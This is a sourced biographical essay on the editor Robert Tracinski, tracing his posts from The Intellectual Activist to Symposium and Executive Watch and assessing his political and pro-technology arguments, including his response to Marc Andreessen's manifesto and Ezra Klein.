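# Robert Tracinski's career: from The Intellectual Activist to Symposium

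## Positions held and publications edited

Robert Tracinski is an American essayist and editor who writes about politics, philosophy and technology. He studied philosophy at the University of Chicago, began his career in the movement around the novelist Ayn Rand, and now edits *Symposium*, a journal of political liberalism on the newsletter platform Substack. Liberalism here means the tradition of individual rights, limited government and open debate, not the American left. He also writes *The Free Market Futurist*, a Substack newsletter on innovation and economic growth that covers artificial intelligence, a subject he came to as a political essayist with a settled philosophy rather than as an engineer. Reletter, a commercial newsletter directory, lists 39 issues, including "The AI Doomsday Cult" and "The Birth of the 'Progress Movement'".

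The movement named in that second title formed around progress studies, the study of what causes scientific, technological and economic progress and how to speed it up. The entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the economist Tyler Cowen proposed the field under that name in 2019.

Tracinski started from Objectivism, Ayn Rand's philosophy. It holds that reality exists independently of anyone's consciousness and that people know it through their senses and reason. Its ethics is a form of egoism, holding that the moral purpose of a person's life is their own happiness, which comes through productive work. Its politics follows from its ethics, since Rand thought that only laissez-faire capitalism fully respects individual rights. She put much of this into her fiction. In *Atlas Shrugged* (1957), the inventors and industrialists of a decaying America go on strike, led by the engineer John Galt, and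 the economy collapses.

Rand died in 1982, and her followers soon fell out over who could speak for her philosophy. Leonard Peikoff, her heir, founded the Ayn Rand Institute in 1985 with the businessman Ed Snider. In 1989 Peter Schwartz, a writer close to Peikoff, attacked the philosopher David Kelley for giving a talk to a libertarian bookseller. Schwartz argued that speaking there gave moral approval to a shop that sold anarchist literature and books he considered defamatory of Rand. Kelley answered that Schwartz had misread the principle. Peikoff took Schwartz's side in print and told anyone who agreed with Kelley to leave the movement. Kelley set up a rival institute, which has been called The Atlas Society since 2006. It promotes what it calls "open Objectivism", and its author pages carry a notice that welcoming a writer does not mean endorsing the writer's statements.

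Tracinski became editor of *The Intellectual Activist* some years after the magazine published Peikoff's essay against Kelley. He later became a senior fellow at Kelley's organisation, so he has worked on both sides of the deepest split in the movement.

Most of the evidence for the order of Tracinski's jobs comes from author notes, the short biographies that outlets print beside articles. A note is good evidence that he held a title when it was written, but many notes are undated and outlets seldom correct them. The first and last dated mentions of a post therefore often have to serve as estimates of when he started and left.

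| Title | Outlet and who ran it | Dates | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor | *The Intellectual Activist*; Peter Schwartz founded it in 1979 | From 1996; print edition ended before August 2012 | Ended |
| Editor | *TIA Daily*, later *The Tracinski Letter*; Tracinski | Running by January 2007; new name in August 2012 | Probably running |
| Senior writer | *The Federalist*; founders Ben Domenech and Sean Davis | Some time between 2013 and 2019 | Absent from his later notes |
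| Title unknown | RealClearFuture; the RealClear group of websites | Unknown, but after August 2012 | Absent from his later notes |
| Editor | *Symposium*; Tracinski | Running by July 2021 | Probably running |
| Columnist | *Discourse*; the Mercatus Center | By February 2023, to August 2025 at the latest | Magazine closed |
| Senior fellow | The Atlas Society; founder David Kelley | In post in May 2025 | Unconfirmed |
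| Director | Executive Watch; *The UnPopulist* | From 27 February 2025 | Project running, his role unconfirmed |

### From The Intellectual Activist to The Tracinski Letter

*The Intellectual Activist* was a small periodical that applied Objectivism to current events, and Ayn Rand recommended it to her readers. An early issue, *The Intellectual Activist (Vol. 4, No. 02)* (Schwartz, 1985), gave most of its space to one article, "America Hijacked", which blamed the country's failure to deter terrorism on intellectual rather than military weakness. Short notes filled the rest. The magazine was aligned with the Ayn Rand Institute from 1985, and the institute's shop sells the Vol. 4, No. 02 issue as a PDF.

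In his Substack profile, Schwartz gives his years as founding editor and publisher as 1979 to 1990. According to other accounts, he stayed until 1991, when Robert Stubblefield took over. The dates are easy to reconcile if Schwartz finished at the end of 1990 and Stubblefield began early in 1991. Stubblefield stayed until 1996, and Tracinski followed.

Under Tracinski, *The Intellectual Activist* separated from the Ayn Rand Institute, where he stopped working in 2005. In a January 2007 letter to readers, he cited internal disputes over political issues as one of his reasons for leaving. By then he was also publishing an online newsletter, *TIA Daily*, named after the magazine's initials. The print edition ended in the following years, though the exact date is unclear, and the newsletter continued alone. He renamed it *The Tracinski Letter* in August 2012.

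The three titles that can look like separate publications on Tracinski's CV were one enterprise, named first after a movement magazine and later after Tracinski himself. He kept the subscriber newsletter and renamed it, so there was no clear point at which he left Objectivist publishing for general commentary.

The newsletter has since moved to Substack, where it is called *News and Analysis from an Individualist Perspective*. Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists 1,286 issues and a daily schedule. The count is undated and was probably generated by software, but even as a rough figure it makes the *Letter* by far the largest body of his work on Substack. Rand still came up in the *Letter*. In a post written while Joe Biden was still running against Donald Trump, Tracinski directed readers to another newsletter, for a book project called *Prophet of Causation*, where he had been examining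 Rand's relation to the Stoics.

### The Federalist, RealClearFuture and the guide to Atlas Shrugged

Alongside his own newsletter, Tracinski wrote for *The Federalist*, a conservative web magazine that began in 2013. The evidence for his title there is second-hand. *Robert Tracinski has a position (Senior Writer) at The Federalist*, an entry in LittleSis, a database of connections among prominent people, reproduces the magazine's author note, which lists him as a senior writer and occasional guest host of its radio programme. It also lists appearances on Rush Limbaugh's show and "The O'Reilly Factor", two of the biggest platforms in American conservative media at the time.

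LittleSis still lists Tracinski's job at *The Federalist* as current, but the entry has not been updated for more than seven years, so the author note dates from 2019 or earlier. None of his dated notes from 2023 onwards mentions the magazine. He no longer held the title by then, but the month and circumstances of his departure are unknown.

Tracinski's role at RealClearFuture, which belonged to the RealClear family of news and opinion sites, is even less clear. The only evidence of his work there is an undated podcast page for Becoming An Ayn Rand Hero, a programme for admirers of Rand's novels. The page directs listeners to *The Tracinski Letter* and "Real Clear Future" for his latest writing and lists futurism among his subjects, along with politics and Objectivism. It must date from after August 2012 because it uses the *Letter*'s present name, but it does not show whether he edited the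 site or only wrote for it. No author note gives him a post at The Bulwark, the site that conservatives opposed to Trump started in 2018, though he may have written for it.

Tracinski's first book on Rand, *So Who Is John Galt Anyway? A Reader's Guide to Ayn Rand's Atlas Shrugged*, came out no later than 2020, when Roger Bissell reviewed it in a journal of Rand studies (*Who John Galt Is*, Bissell 2020). Bissell compared it with a guide by Curry and Trifiletti that takes the novel's thirty chapters in order. Tracinski's book is a collection of mostly freestanding essays, which Bissell, writing from within the field, found insightful and inspirational. The essays are for readers who already have some interest in the novel and are not a scholarly commentary. Tracinski published this, his main book on Rand, after he had begun working in conservative journalism and a decade and a half after he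 left the Ayn Rand Institute.

### Symposium and Discourse

*Symposium* existed by 18 July 2021, when Schofield and Lindeskog (2021) introduced Tracinski as its creator on their podcast, in *Interview with Robert Tracinski*. He signed its founding statement as editor. Its stated purpose was to bring together centre-left liberals, market-friendly neoliberals, classical liberals and libertarians to argue about what a free society requires. *Symposium* opened with a conversation between the conservative columnist George Will and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

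Tracinski planned the journal around broad topics, with several writers approaching each from a different angle and podcasts in between. The main articles would be free. Subscribers would pay for extra posts and the right to comment, and he suggested that founding members pay $1,000. The statement mentions no institute or magazine company. As with the *Letter*, he ran the journal himself and asked readers to help fund it.

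The Mercatus Center, a research centre for market-oriented ideas at George Mason University, funded *Discourse* from the start. Reletter's page on *Discourse Magazine* lists both the centre and Tracinski among the magazine's authors. The earliest dated note that calls him a columnist there is AdamSmithWorks' *Robert Tracinski on Left and Right Illiberalism* (24 February 2023), though he may have started well before then.

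Hot Air's *A Fond Farewell to 'Discourse' Magazine* (2025) quotes the editors' announcement that *Discourse* would stop publishing at the end of August 2025, after nearly five years and more than 1,500 essays, which puts its launch in the second half of 2020. The editors attributed the closure to a year-long reorganisation at Mercatus that also ended several other programmes. Discourse Magazine's *The Death (and Rebirth?) of the Ideas Business* (2025), sent to subscribers in the magazine's last week, discusses a complaint that young opponents of authoritarianism have few training schemes and career paths.

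Tracinski's column at *Discourse* ended because a funder reorganised. The title "columnist at Discourse" disappeared from his author notes in 2025, the year in which he was writing most heavily against Trump, so the notes alone could suggest a political break. For posts whose endings have no explanation on file, above all the one at *The Federalist*, the disappearance of a title is evidence only that he left.

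### The Atlas Society and Executive Watch

In May 2025, Tracinski called himself a senior fellow at The Atlas Society on his Bluesky profile, and an undated note at the magazine Quillette gives him the same title. The society's own page lists him only as an author, though it refers in general terms to its "faculty". It also describes him as the editor of *Symposium*, the writer of the *Letter* and a columnist for *Discourse*, which no longer exists, so the page is evidently out of date. He probably did hold the fellowship, since the society would likely have noticed if he had falsely claimed it in public for months, but it is unknown when it began or whether it continues.

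Tracinski's newest post is head of Executive Watch, a project of *The UnPopulist*, an online magazine belonging to the Institute for the Study of Modern Authoritarianism. *The UnPopulist Launches Executive Watch* (Tracinski, 2025) announced the project on 27 February 2025, five weeks into Trump's second term, with a letter from the magazine's editor-in-chief, Shikha Dalmia, introducing him. Executive Watch is a running catalogue of what its compilers regard as abuses of presidential power. It has five categories, from "personal grift" to "policy illegality", and Dalmia wanted it to leave out ordinary disagreements over policy. Tracinski was also to commission essays from legal scholars on how to limit the presidency, and to interview experts for a podcast. *The UnPopulist* calls him "director of Executive Watch" in its introduction to one of those interviews, with the *New York Times* columnist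 David French.

A second book from the same months, *Dictator From Day One*, is a 162-page work on Trump and the Constitution that Goodreads dates to 17 September 2025. A week later, *The Danger of One-Man Rule* (2025), a review in Splice Today, described the book as addressing the key political issue of the day.

Executive Watch was still running more than a year after the book came out, publishing a new set of entries on 1 November 2026 in *The State Department Is Basing Promotions on an Illegal Trump Loyalty Test* (Executive Watch, 2026). New sets now appear every other week, less often than the several updates a week Dalmia had hoped for, under a collective byline that doesn't name a director. Tracinski's author note at *The UnPopulist* still calls him director, but it also invites readers to pre-order *Dictator From Day One*, so he must have written it before mid-September 2025 and not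 updated it since. He may well still run the project, but the note is too old to show whether he does.

That biography is also the first to omit both *Discourse* and The Atlas Society. It names only Executive Watch and the two newsletters he owns, *Symposium* and *The Tracinski Letter*. *Symposium* has been the quieter of the two. Reletter's page on it counts 82 issues and puts its paying subscribers in the "tens". Reletter also ranks the *Letter* 121st in Substack's charts, without giving a date. *Discourse*'s editors, in a farewell quoted by Hot Air, wrote that the magazine as a whole had reached millions of readers. The *Symposium* page gives only relative dates, but its newest issue came about a year after a run of podcasts on Trump's second term, which places it in 2026. In that issue Tracinski announced a new project and said he would divide it between the two newsletters.

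## Political essays and interviews

When Donald Trump first ran for president, Tracinski was writing for *The Federalist* and already making most of his current arguments against Trump there, but his view of who else was on his side changed over the next five years. The dated essays that show this begin in January 2016. There is much less evidence about his years at *The Intellectual Activist*, and the only evidence of why he left the Ayn Rand Institute is his 2007 letter to readers. The essays are also a tiny sample of his work, as his newsletter runs to well over a thousand issues, so they are better evidence of when he made an argument than of how often he made it.

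### The case against Trump in The Federalist

In January 2016 the conservative magazine *National Review* published a symposium of 22 writers opposed to Trump's nomination. In *The Line In The Sand Against Donald Trump*, Tracinski (2016) pointed out how little the contributors had in common. They included the populist broadcaster Glenn Beck, the libertarian David Boaz, the religious conservative Russell Moore and Ben Domenech, a founder of *The Federalist*. He thought they were united by standing for ideas, while Trump offered the country only himself. He expected the Republican establishment to accept Trump as a dealmaker, because its own business was making deals, but he thought writers had to decide whether they had meant what they had been saying for decades. He hoped the symposium would make supporting Trump count as a betrayal of the cause, and he did not think Trump could win the nomination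 with nearly all of the right's intellectual leaders against him.

By the end of May 2016, with Trump on course to win the Republican nomination, Tracinski had turned to what the party stood to lose. *The Ultimate Argument For #NeverTrump*, published in The Federalist, opens with the best case he had heard on the other side, that America has so many institutions and so long a constitutional history that no one man can do it much harm. He answered that the Republican Party was itself one of those institutions. However badly it lived up to its ideals, it still treated defending liberty and the Constitution as part of its job. If it stopped, he argued, the parties would compete to loot the country for their own supporters.

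In December, after the election, Tracinski (2016) quoted that passage at length in *In 2016, Did Donald Trump Banish Principles from Politics?* He wrote that "America First" was only a motive. A principle would be a universal rule about what America stands for and how to protect it, such as the statement in the Declaration of Independence that governments exist to secure rights. He argued that most politicians betray their principles, but by pretending to follow them they at least concede that the principles exist. Trump did not pretend, and Tracinski feared that the Republican Party would learn to do the same. He thought this had already started. Religious conservatives who had condemned Bill Clinton's adultery now called objections to Trump "rigid moralism", and Mike Pence, the incoming vice-president, was telling reporters that the free market had been failing America.

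Tracinski refers to Ayn Rand throughout this essay, although he wrote it for a conservative magazine. He compared Trump's new supporters to Jim Taggart, a villain of *Atlas Shrugged* who pleads that hard times leave no room for principle. He called Rand "the ultimate source for principled advocacy of the free market" and was pleased that she had influenced some of Trump's cabinet choices. He also blamed his own side, writing that conservatives had spent fifty years siding with the regular guy against the intellectuals and had left their own intellectuals unable to expose a fraud.

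Tracinski's opposition to Trump was common among Objectivists. Onkar Ghate of the Ayn Rand Institute warned within days of the 2016 election that America had taken its "first step toward dictatorship" (Ghate, 2016). Capitalism Magazine's *Why Vote Anti-Democrat This Election* (2020) reported that Leonard Peikoff had refused to vote for Trump in 2016. It also reported that Peter Schwartz thought Trump was stripping the Republican Party of its pro-capitalist elements, and that the podcaster Yaron Brook's "dream scenario" was Joe Biden as president with a Republican Congress. Objectivists still disagreed about how to vote in 2020, as the article's title suggests.

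### The break with The Federalist

The Daily Beast's *The Federalist Embraces Anti-Anti Trumpism, Loses Its Way* described *The Federalist* as having turned from opposing Trump to attacking his opponents. The article named one contributor, the defence scholar Tom Nichols, as worried about the magazine's direction.

There is no statement on file from Tracinski about why he stopped writing for *The Federalist*. In March 2020, soon after the magazine ran an article encouraging people to catch the coronavirus on purpose, he attacked it in The Bulwark, the anti-Trump conservative site. Raw Story's *'Menace to public health'* (2020) quotes him calling it a "conspiracy-mongering partisan rag" that had once represented a real range of ideas on the right. He accused Domenech of playing down the disease in public while his own family took precautions against it. Raw Story also reports that Tracinski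 had worked at the magazine for five years. It began in 2013, so he must have left in 2018 or later. The attack would fit a political break, but he made it after leaving and did not say in it why he left.

Tracinski's quarrel with Domenech began before the pandemic. In the spring of 2019 the conservative writer Sohrab Ahmari attacked David French, then at *National Review*, for relying on persuasion and good manners in the culture war. Ahmari built on a manifesto in the religious journal *First Things* that rejected the "Dead Consensus" of the old conservative movement. *Sohrab Ahmari and the Futile Rage of the Illiberal Conservatives* (Tracinski, 2019) argued that the dispute was about ends rather than manners, and that Ahmari wanted above all a state that would use its power to promote religious morality.

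Tracinski summarized the manifesto as arguing that the progressive left's real passion was individual autonomy, so autonomy was the problem and anyone on the right who defended liberty was helping the enemy. He rejected the premise because he thought the left wanted to control people's choices. He also thought Ahmari had American history backwards, since the colonists had fought to stop Parliament giving a bishop political power over them. His most interesting point concerned fusionism, the Cold War alliance of religious conservatives, free-marketers and anti-communist hawks. Religious conservatives had told their secular partners for decades that liberty needed a religious foundation. If they now held that religion was at odds with liberty, they had wrecked their own argument. Tracinski counted himself among those who defend freedom on a secular basis, which is Rand's position, though he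 didn't name her.

He ended with the practical objection that Ahmari and Domenech were intellectuals who had given up on persuasion, and he could not see how else they expected to gain power. Domenech, whom Tracinski had praised three years earlier for standing up to Trump, had sided with Ahmari and mocked television panellists for saying "I think". Tracinski noted that Domenech was one himself. No reply from Ahmari or Domenech is on file.

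Tracinski kept his economic views when he changed outlets. In the same month as his attack on *The Federalist*, he defended free markets in The Bulwark against commentators who thought the pandemic had refuted libertarianism. In *We're All Libertarians Now*, Tracinski (2020) blamed Washington for monopolising coronavirus testing and shutting out better private tests, and said price controls in New York had worsened the shortage of hand sanitiser. He argued that most of the shutdown had come from thousands of businesses and private organisations deciding for themselves, more than a week before governors gave orders. He allowed government one clear role, the quarantine of infected people, because no one has a right to pass on a deadly disease. His argument about voluntary action is weaker than he made it sound, because he credited school boards, which are part of government, with leading the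 way.

### From fusionism to a liberal alliance

In the 2019 essay, Tracinski still wrote as a member of the right, defending it from a faction. He described the whole left as seeking "totalitarian control of individual human choices". Fourteen months later, he proposed an alliance with part of the left.

In *What if It's All Burned Down Already?*, Tracinski (2020) joined a debate among Republicans who opposed Trump about whether the whole party deserved to lose that November. He thought they were asking the wrong question, because many of them assumed that the Reagan-era coalition would return once Trump had gone. In his account, a shared resentment of "coastal elites" had hidden the differences between religious conservatives, free-marketers and hawks, which were now in the open. Some religious conservatives felt cheated because the free-marketers had got tax cuts while they had got gay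 marriage and emptier churches. Tracinski replied that he knew no free-marketer who thought his side had won a major battle since the 1990s. The same religious conservatives tended to sympathise with Russia and Hungary, which set them against the hawks. Tracinski thought Trump had made things worse by insulting allies, whereas a prudent politician would have stayed polite even while betraying them.

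Tracinski now argued that the left's coalition was splitting too, between an illiberal wing given to online mobs and censorship and a centre-left that had begun to defend open debate. He concluded that centre-left liberals who saw some value in markets might have more in common with free-market conservatives than either group had with its old partners. He called this combination "neo-classical liberalism".

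The essay's election forecast was poor. Tracinski expected voters to vote out the Republicans in Congress along with Trump, but the party gained seats in the House. His description of the intellectuals has proved more accurate than his description of the voters, who stayed in the coalition he had declared broken and returned Trump to office in 2024.

*Symposium*, which was running by the following July, was his attempt to bring the proposed alliance together. In its founding statement he defined liberalism as "advocacy of a free society", the meaning political philosophers give the word, and named two opponents, "the pro-censorship left and the nationalist right". The rest of the statement is mostly about how people choose political allies. *Symposium* would reject the horseshoe theory, which says the far left and far right bend round until they nearly meet. Tracinski reasoned that if communism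 and fascism are so alike, a spectrum that puts them at opposite ends measures the wrong thing. He preferred a spectrum from liberal to illiberal, and cited in support a 1964 speech in which Ronald Reagan said there was no left or right, only up towards freedom or down towards totalitarianism.

He thought the old line tempted people to excuse authoritarians on their own side, whom they assumed meant well, and to shun opponents they agreed with more. He thought it also ended serious argument. Allies assumed they agreed on fundamentals, and opponents assumed the other side was acting in bad faith, so nobody discussed fundamentals.

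By Rand's laissez-faire standard, a centre-left liberal who supports a large welfare state isn't an advocate of a free society. Tracinski needed a looser test to include such people. The drawback is that the statement sets no limit on the role of the state, and he said he did not expect the members to agree. That is workable for a journal of debate, but would be less so for a political movement.

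In *The Enemy of My Enemy*, a November 2021 essay for the magazine *Quillette*, Tracinski (2021) discussed a "new deal" that Yoram Hazony, a leading national conservative, had proposed between nationalists and "anti-Marxist liberals". The deal would have recruited the centre-left to join the nationalists against the far left, whereas Tracinski wanted the centre-left to help him oppose both.

### The interviews

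The alliance was already forming on Tracinski's podcast, Salon of the Refused, before he had a journal for it. In May 2019, a few weeks before the Ahmari essay, Steven Pinker came on to discuss the Enlightenment, and they also talked about Rand and the welfare state. French followed in September to talk about "David French-ism". That December the journalist Cathy Young joined Tracinski for an episode on being stuck between illiberal movements on the right and the left, eight months before he wrote about both in The Bulwark. George Will appeared in September 2020 to discuss the growth of statism among conservatives. *Symposium* later opened with a conversation between Will and Pinker, both of whom had been guests on the podcast.

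Tracinski's guest on the 6 October 2020 episode was Helen Pluckrose, then editor of the magazine *Areo* and co-author of *Cynical Theories*. They discussed how postmodernism, a school of radical doubt, could have produced the dogmatism of "woke" politics, and how the culture had lost both individualism and universalism. They also asked whether Immanuel Kant was the first postmodernist. That question comes from Objectivism, since Rand blamed Kant more than any other philosopher for the modern attack on reason. They ended by discussing liberalism as an intellectual system, the subject he would later build *Symposium* around. His allies had changed by then, but he still looked for the source of political trouble in bad philosophy.

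Later interviews cover similar ground. In July 2021 he told Schofield and Lindeskog that he would rather defend "Enlightenment Civilization" than "Western Civilization", which ties what he is defending to a set of ideas rather than to a region or an ancestry. In a February 2023 episode of The Great Antidote, an AdamSmithWorks podcast, he and the host, Juliette Sellgren, discussed how left and right illiberalism differ, what they share and why he was optimistic about beating them. By then *Symposium* was more than a year old. The 2019 and 2020 episodes are better evidence of his change of direction, because he recorded them while it was happening and people tend to remember such changes as tidier than they were.

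### Executive Watch and Dictator From Day One

Tracinski returned to his first subject during Trump's second term, this time compiling evidence. In a note on the launch of Executive Watch in February 2025, he wrote that the project would help people notice what was happening and later know what to undo.

A typical entry has a headline, a date, a short description of the act, an extract from a news report and a comment on the law or power at stake. Under "policy illegality", the first batch included Trump's decision not to enforce the ban on TikTok that Congress had passed and the Supreme Court had upheld, with the comment that the law gave him no power to suspend it. It also included $80 million in federal emergency funds that the administration took back from New York City's bank accounts. "Political corruption" included an order to drop the bribery case against the city's mayor, Eric Adams,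 which the entry called a clear exchange for his support. "Presidential retribution" included a prosecutor's letter to a Democratic congressman over a metaphor about bringing weapons to a bar fight. "Power consolidation" included Trump's lawsuit against CBS, and "personal grift" included a federal aviation contract for Elon Musk's Starlink internet system while Musk was leading cuts to government spending.

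To qualify, an act has to be illegal, unconstitutional or a severe departure from the norms of the office. A court can settle whether an act is illegal or unconstitutional, but the compilers decide what counts as a severe departure, and they have interpreted it generously. The CBS entry, for example, is dated 17 January 2025, three days before Trump took office, when he had no presidential powers to abuse. The entries also depend on other people's reporting, which makes them easy to check but limits the catalogue to what the press has already found. A larger problem is that the catalogue covers only one president. Shikha Dalmia, the editor who launched it, wrote that nearly every president had abused the office and that readers had to see how exceptional Trump was, but they can't see that from a list of his acts alone.

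The full list has become long. The UnPopulist's *Massive Insider Trading Can't Be Ruled Out of Trump's Carnival of Grift* (2026), a roundup from late May, directs readers to two versions of it, one sorted by date and the other by category.

In *Dictator From Day One*, Tracinski returned to the intellectuals he had mocked in 2019, when he called Ahmari's programme a fantasy of power that would do harm mainly by splitting the right. The book takes the danger more seriously. In a passage quoted by Splice Today, he warns that ideologues who help install an authoritarian never get the system they wanted, only "whatever that leader chooses to impose", and that their churches end up under his control with everything else.

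The available Objectivist response to the book is favorable. *Two Books to Help Stop Trump's Tyranny*, a review in the Objectivist journal *The Objective Standard*, compared it to Thomas Paine's pamphlets of 1776 and credited it with offering solutions. Tracinski had also kept his ties to David Kelley's side of the movement. *Is America an Idea?*, an Atlas Society webinar in September 2025, paired Kelley with Tracinski, who was billed as a senior fellow. They set out to defend the view that ideas define the American nation against nationalists on the right and a hostile left, the same opponents *Symposium* had started with.

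## Essays on technology, progress and artificial intelligence

Most of Tracinski's political essays are about things going wrong, but his interest in technology grew out of a series in which he asked why so much of the world had been getting richer and freer when, by the usual Objectivist account of history, it should have been falling apart.

### What Went Right?

Tracinski first published the essays in 2006, according to Goodreads, while he was still running *The Intellectual Activist*, and republished them as a short book, *What Went Right?*, in 2022. In them, he disputes the usual Objectivist explanation of the influence of ideas. In her essay "For the New Intellectual", Ayn Rand compared intellectuals to the field agents of an army whose commander-in-chief is the philosopher. They carry the philosopher's ideas from the "ivory tower" to professors, writers and politicians, and finally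 to "the man in the street". Objectivists think university philosophy has long been bad, so on this theory everything it influences should be getting worse.

Tracinski saw the problem with this when he reviewed the magazine's first 25 years. In *What Drives History?* (2022), an Atlas Society talk, he recalled long articles about the energy crisis, inflation and the Soviet threat, but almost nothing about how any of them ended. The magazine ran only one article on the fall of the Soviet Union. Its writers covered subjects that fitted the expected decline and dropped them when they no longer did.

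Tracinski kept Rand's premise that ideas move history but argued that many of the good ones start in specific fields rather than in philosophy. His main example was the economist Julian Simon, who called the human mind "the ultimate resource" because people can always find new ways to use the physical world. That idea is close to the theme of *Atlas Shrugged*, but Simon reached it through his own work in economics, not by applying Rand. Tracinski's longer example was ancient Greece, where medicine, drama, history and architecture had all flourished before Aristotle. Aristotle summed up in philosophy what people in other fields had already learned to do, and philosophy could then pass that achievement on to later civilisations.

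In Tracinski's theory, good ideas reach people who never read philosophy through scientific and technological education, global capitalism and representative government. People adopt these because they make life better, and pick up the habits of thought behind them. An engineer, for example, already assumes that things behave according to their nature, so a philosophy of reason will seem nearly self-evident to her. Tracinski called such assumptions implicit ideas. He thought bad ideas mostly spread from the top down, because nobody working closely with the evidence would arrive at them.

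In *What Went Right?*, a review for *The Objective Standard*, Jon Hersey found the theory interesting but doubted how much the implicit ideas explained. Tracinski gave much of the credit for recent progress to Simon and to Manmohan Singh, who opened up India's economy, and both men's ideas were explicit. The institutions on Tracinski's list also came out of long, explicit philosophical debate. Hersey was puzzled by Tracinski's claim that implicit knowledge is knowledge a person has already validated, since it is hard to see how someone could validate an idea without making it explicit. He also thought the Greek timeline was too neat, because Anaxagoras, one of its innovators, was a philosopher and the others were in constant contact with philosophers.

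These objections weaken the account of implicit ideas more than the claim that progress comes from below, because Simon's idea, though explicit, didn't come from a philosophy department.

Another objection was that Tracinski had taken Rand out of context. A sympathetic reader who started a blog to work through the series made this objection in *What Do I Think?* (2013) and the posts around it, while agreeing that Objectivists had a "doom mentality". The army passage describes professional intellectuals, who in Rand's account have existed only since the industrial revolution, and she named the businessman as the other "twin-motor" of progress. The blog also quotes a later Tracinski essay, "Anthemgate", in which he complained that Objectivists had cared less about his evidence than about his departure from the accepted authorities.

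In the 2022 talk he joked that the series had got him kicked out of the Ayn Rand Institute's wing of the movement, then corrected himself and said he had "self deported". He had already been moving towards a more mainstream audience, so he felt free to publish it. He had stopped working at the institute the year before, which fits his account.

The series' examples of what went right have held up better in science and commerce than in politics. Tracinski estimated that about three billion people were on a path to political and economic liberty, but according to the monitoring group Freedom House, political freedom began a long decline at about the time he was writing. His *Dictator From Day One* is about the danger of such a decline in the United States. He went on to write about science and commerce as a separate subject.

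### Prometheus, Frankenstein and the progress movement

At *The Federalist*, Tracinski used Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018) to make a similar case. The John Locke Foundation, a North Carolina think tank, quotes an essay in which he found Pinker's grasp of Enlightenment philosophy shallow but called the book invaluable for documenting 200 years of improvement in human life. His articles for RealClearFuture should show how his thinking developed next, but none is on file, so what he argued in them is unknown.

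Tracinski calls his support for technology Prometheanism, after Prometheus, who in Greek myth stole fire from the gods for humanity and suffered for it. In a passage he later quoted himself, he wrote that reason is humanity's "distinctive natural endowment" and that people have always used it to understand the world and improve their lives. He concluded that remaking nature is natural for human beings, and that we need only "accept who we are". He calls the opposite attitude the "Curse of Frankenstein", after the novel Mary Shelley subtitled "The Modern Prometheus". The essays in which he developed the phrase aren't on file, but he uses it for the habit of telling stories in which an invention turns on its maker.

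*The Free Market Futurist*, whose tagline is "Celebrating and liberating innovation", gave Tracinski a regular place to write about technology and progress. The newsletters it recommends place him close to the mainstream of progress studies. They include Jason Crawford's *The Roots of Progress*, on the history of technology and the philosophy of progress; James Pethokoukis's *Faster, Please!*, on innovation and growth; and *Pessimists Archive*, which collects old fears about things that were then new. None of the three is an Objectivist publication, and Tracinski was writing in *The Free Market Futurist* for readers who might be interested in growth but not in Rand.

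### The Romance of Industry

Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. Tracinski responded in *The Free Market Futurist* with a two-part essay, "The Romance of Industry". The Atlas Society later reposted the essay, and also published the second part separately as *The Disreputable Optimist* (Tracinski, 2024).

Tracinski thought Andreessen's manifesto was "terrific" and said he could match every section with something he had written himself. Andreessen started from the claim that "everything good is downstream of growth". Without growth, he argued, people can gain only at one another's expense, and their societies turn to infighting and decay. He said growth needs intelligence and energy, or ideas and the power to make them real. He cited Simon on the human mind and wanted far more energy for everyone, much of it nuclear.

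Tracinski noticed how much of this came from Rand. The manifesto refers to the "eros" of the train and the skyscraper, and its list of recommended authors includes her character "John Galt".

Some of his reservations were editorial. He thought Andreessen had written 5,000 words where 1,500 would have been more effective, and had tried to fit in every thought he had ever had about technology. Tracinski also disliked a strain of Nietzsche and of "pseudo-masculinity" in the prose, and pointed out that ambition differs from aggression. He found the list of enemies too broad because it put "risk management" and "trust and safety", the industry's name for moderating what users post, beside socialism and central planning. Tracinski thought a company might reasonably do some risk management and some moderation, and that working out how much took more care than a list allowed.

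Tracinski thought Andreessen had a stronger argument against the precautionary principle, which Tracinski described as a rule that "we should stop new technology if we can even imagine any negative effect". Such a rule would have prohibited the use of fire. Andreessen's modern example was nuclear power, and he called the failure to build it perhaps the most catastrophic mistake of his lifetime.

The precautionary principle has milder versions that Tracinski didn't discuss. The one that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992 applies only to threats of serious or irreversible damage. Under it, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for postponing cost-effective precautions. A person could accept that rule and still want nuclear plants, since burning coal also does serious damage. Tracinski makes a good argument against blocking a technology over every imaginable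 harm, but it doesn't settle what to do about a harm that is both plausible and permanent.

Much of the left disliked Andreessen's manifesto. Tracinski conceded one criticism, that Andreessen's firm had put money into dubious cryptocurrencies and Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter instead of building things, but he said this applied to Andreessen, not to his ideas. He was more interested in the supply-side progressives, centre-left writers who want government to make building and innovation easier. The economics writer Noah Smith argued that progress needs both government and private enterprise, which Tracinski called a triumph of hope over experience, but also the most reasonable response. He accused Matt Yglesias of falsely portraying Andreessen as wanting no nuclear safety rules at all.

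### Ezra Klein's objection

Ezra Klein, then the best-known supply-side progressive, shared Andreessen's wish for more invention and admitted that the government had regulated nuclear power too heavily. But he thought the manifesto had the history wrong. He argued that people lost faith in growth in the 1970s because its advocates had failed to see or admit the harm it was doing, such as air pollution that hurt people's lungs and a warming climate. In his view, treating the public's worries with contempt would turn people against growth again.

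Tracinski replied by asking, if people distrust technologies that have hurt them, what nuclear power had done to deserve a campaign to abolish it. He called it the safest, cleanest and most abundant known form of power, and pointed out that Germany was giving it up even though environmentalists regarded climate change as the most urgent problem. He concluded that Klein's real complaint was that Andreessen's arguments were disreputable, and that Klein's own approach was "moral appeasement" of the progressive left.

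The example does show that public fear can far exceed the harm. Even counting Chernobyl, nuclear power has killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal. But Klein had already granted most of that, and his own examples were smog and warming. Tracinski never explains why people were wrong to blame industry for those, so he leaves the main part of the objection unanswered. He could have replied more effectively that more nuclear plants would have reduced both. That would have made distrust of technology part of the cause of the damage Klein described, but it would also have required Tracinski to admit that the damage was real and some of the distrust was justified.

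His answer on persuasion is even weaker, because in 2019 he had criticised Sohrab Ahmari for giving up on persuading people, yet here he treats Klein's advice about winning the public's trust as cowardice. He also claimed that supply-side progressives wanted progress without scaling back any regulations. Klein's admission about nuclear power already counted against that claim, and in 2025 Klein and Derek Thompson published *Abundance*, a book about rules that stop Americans building.

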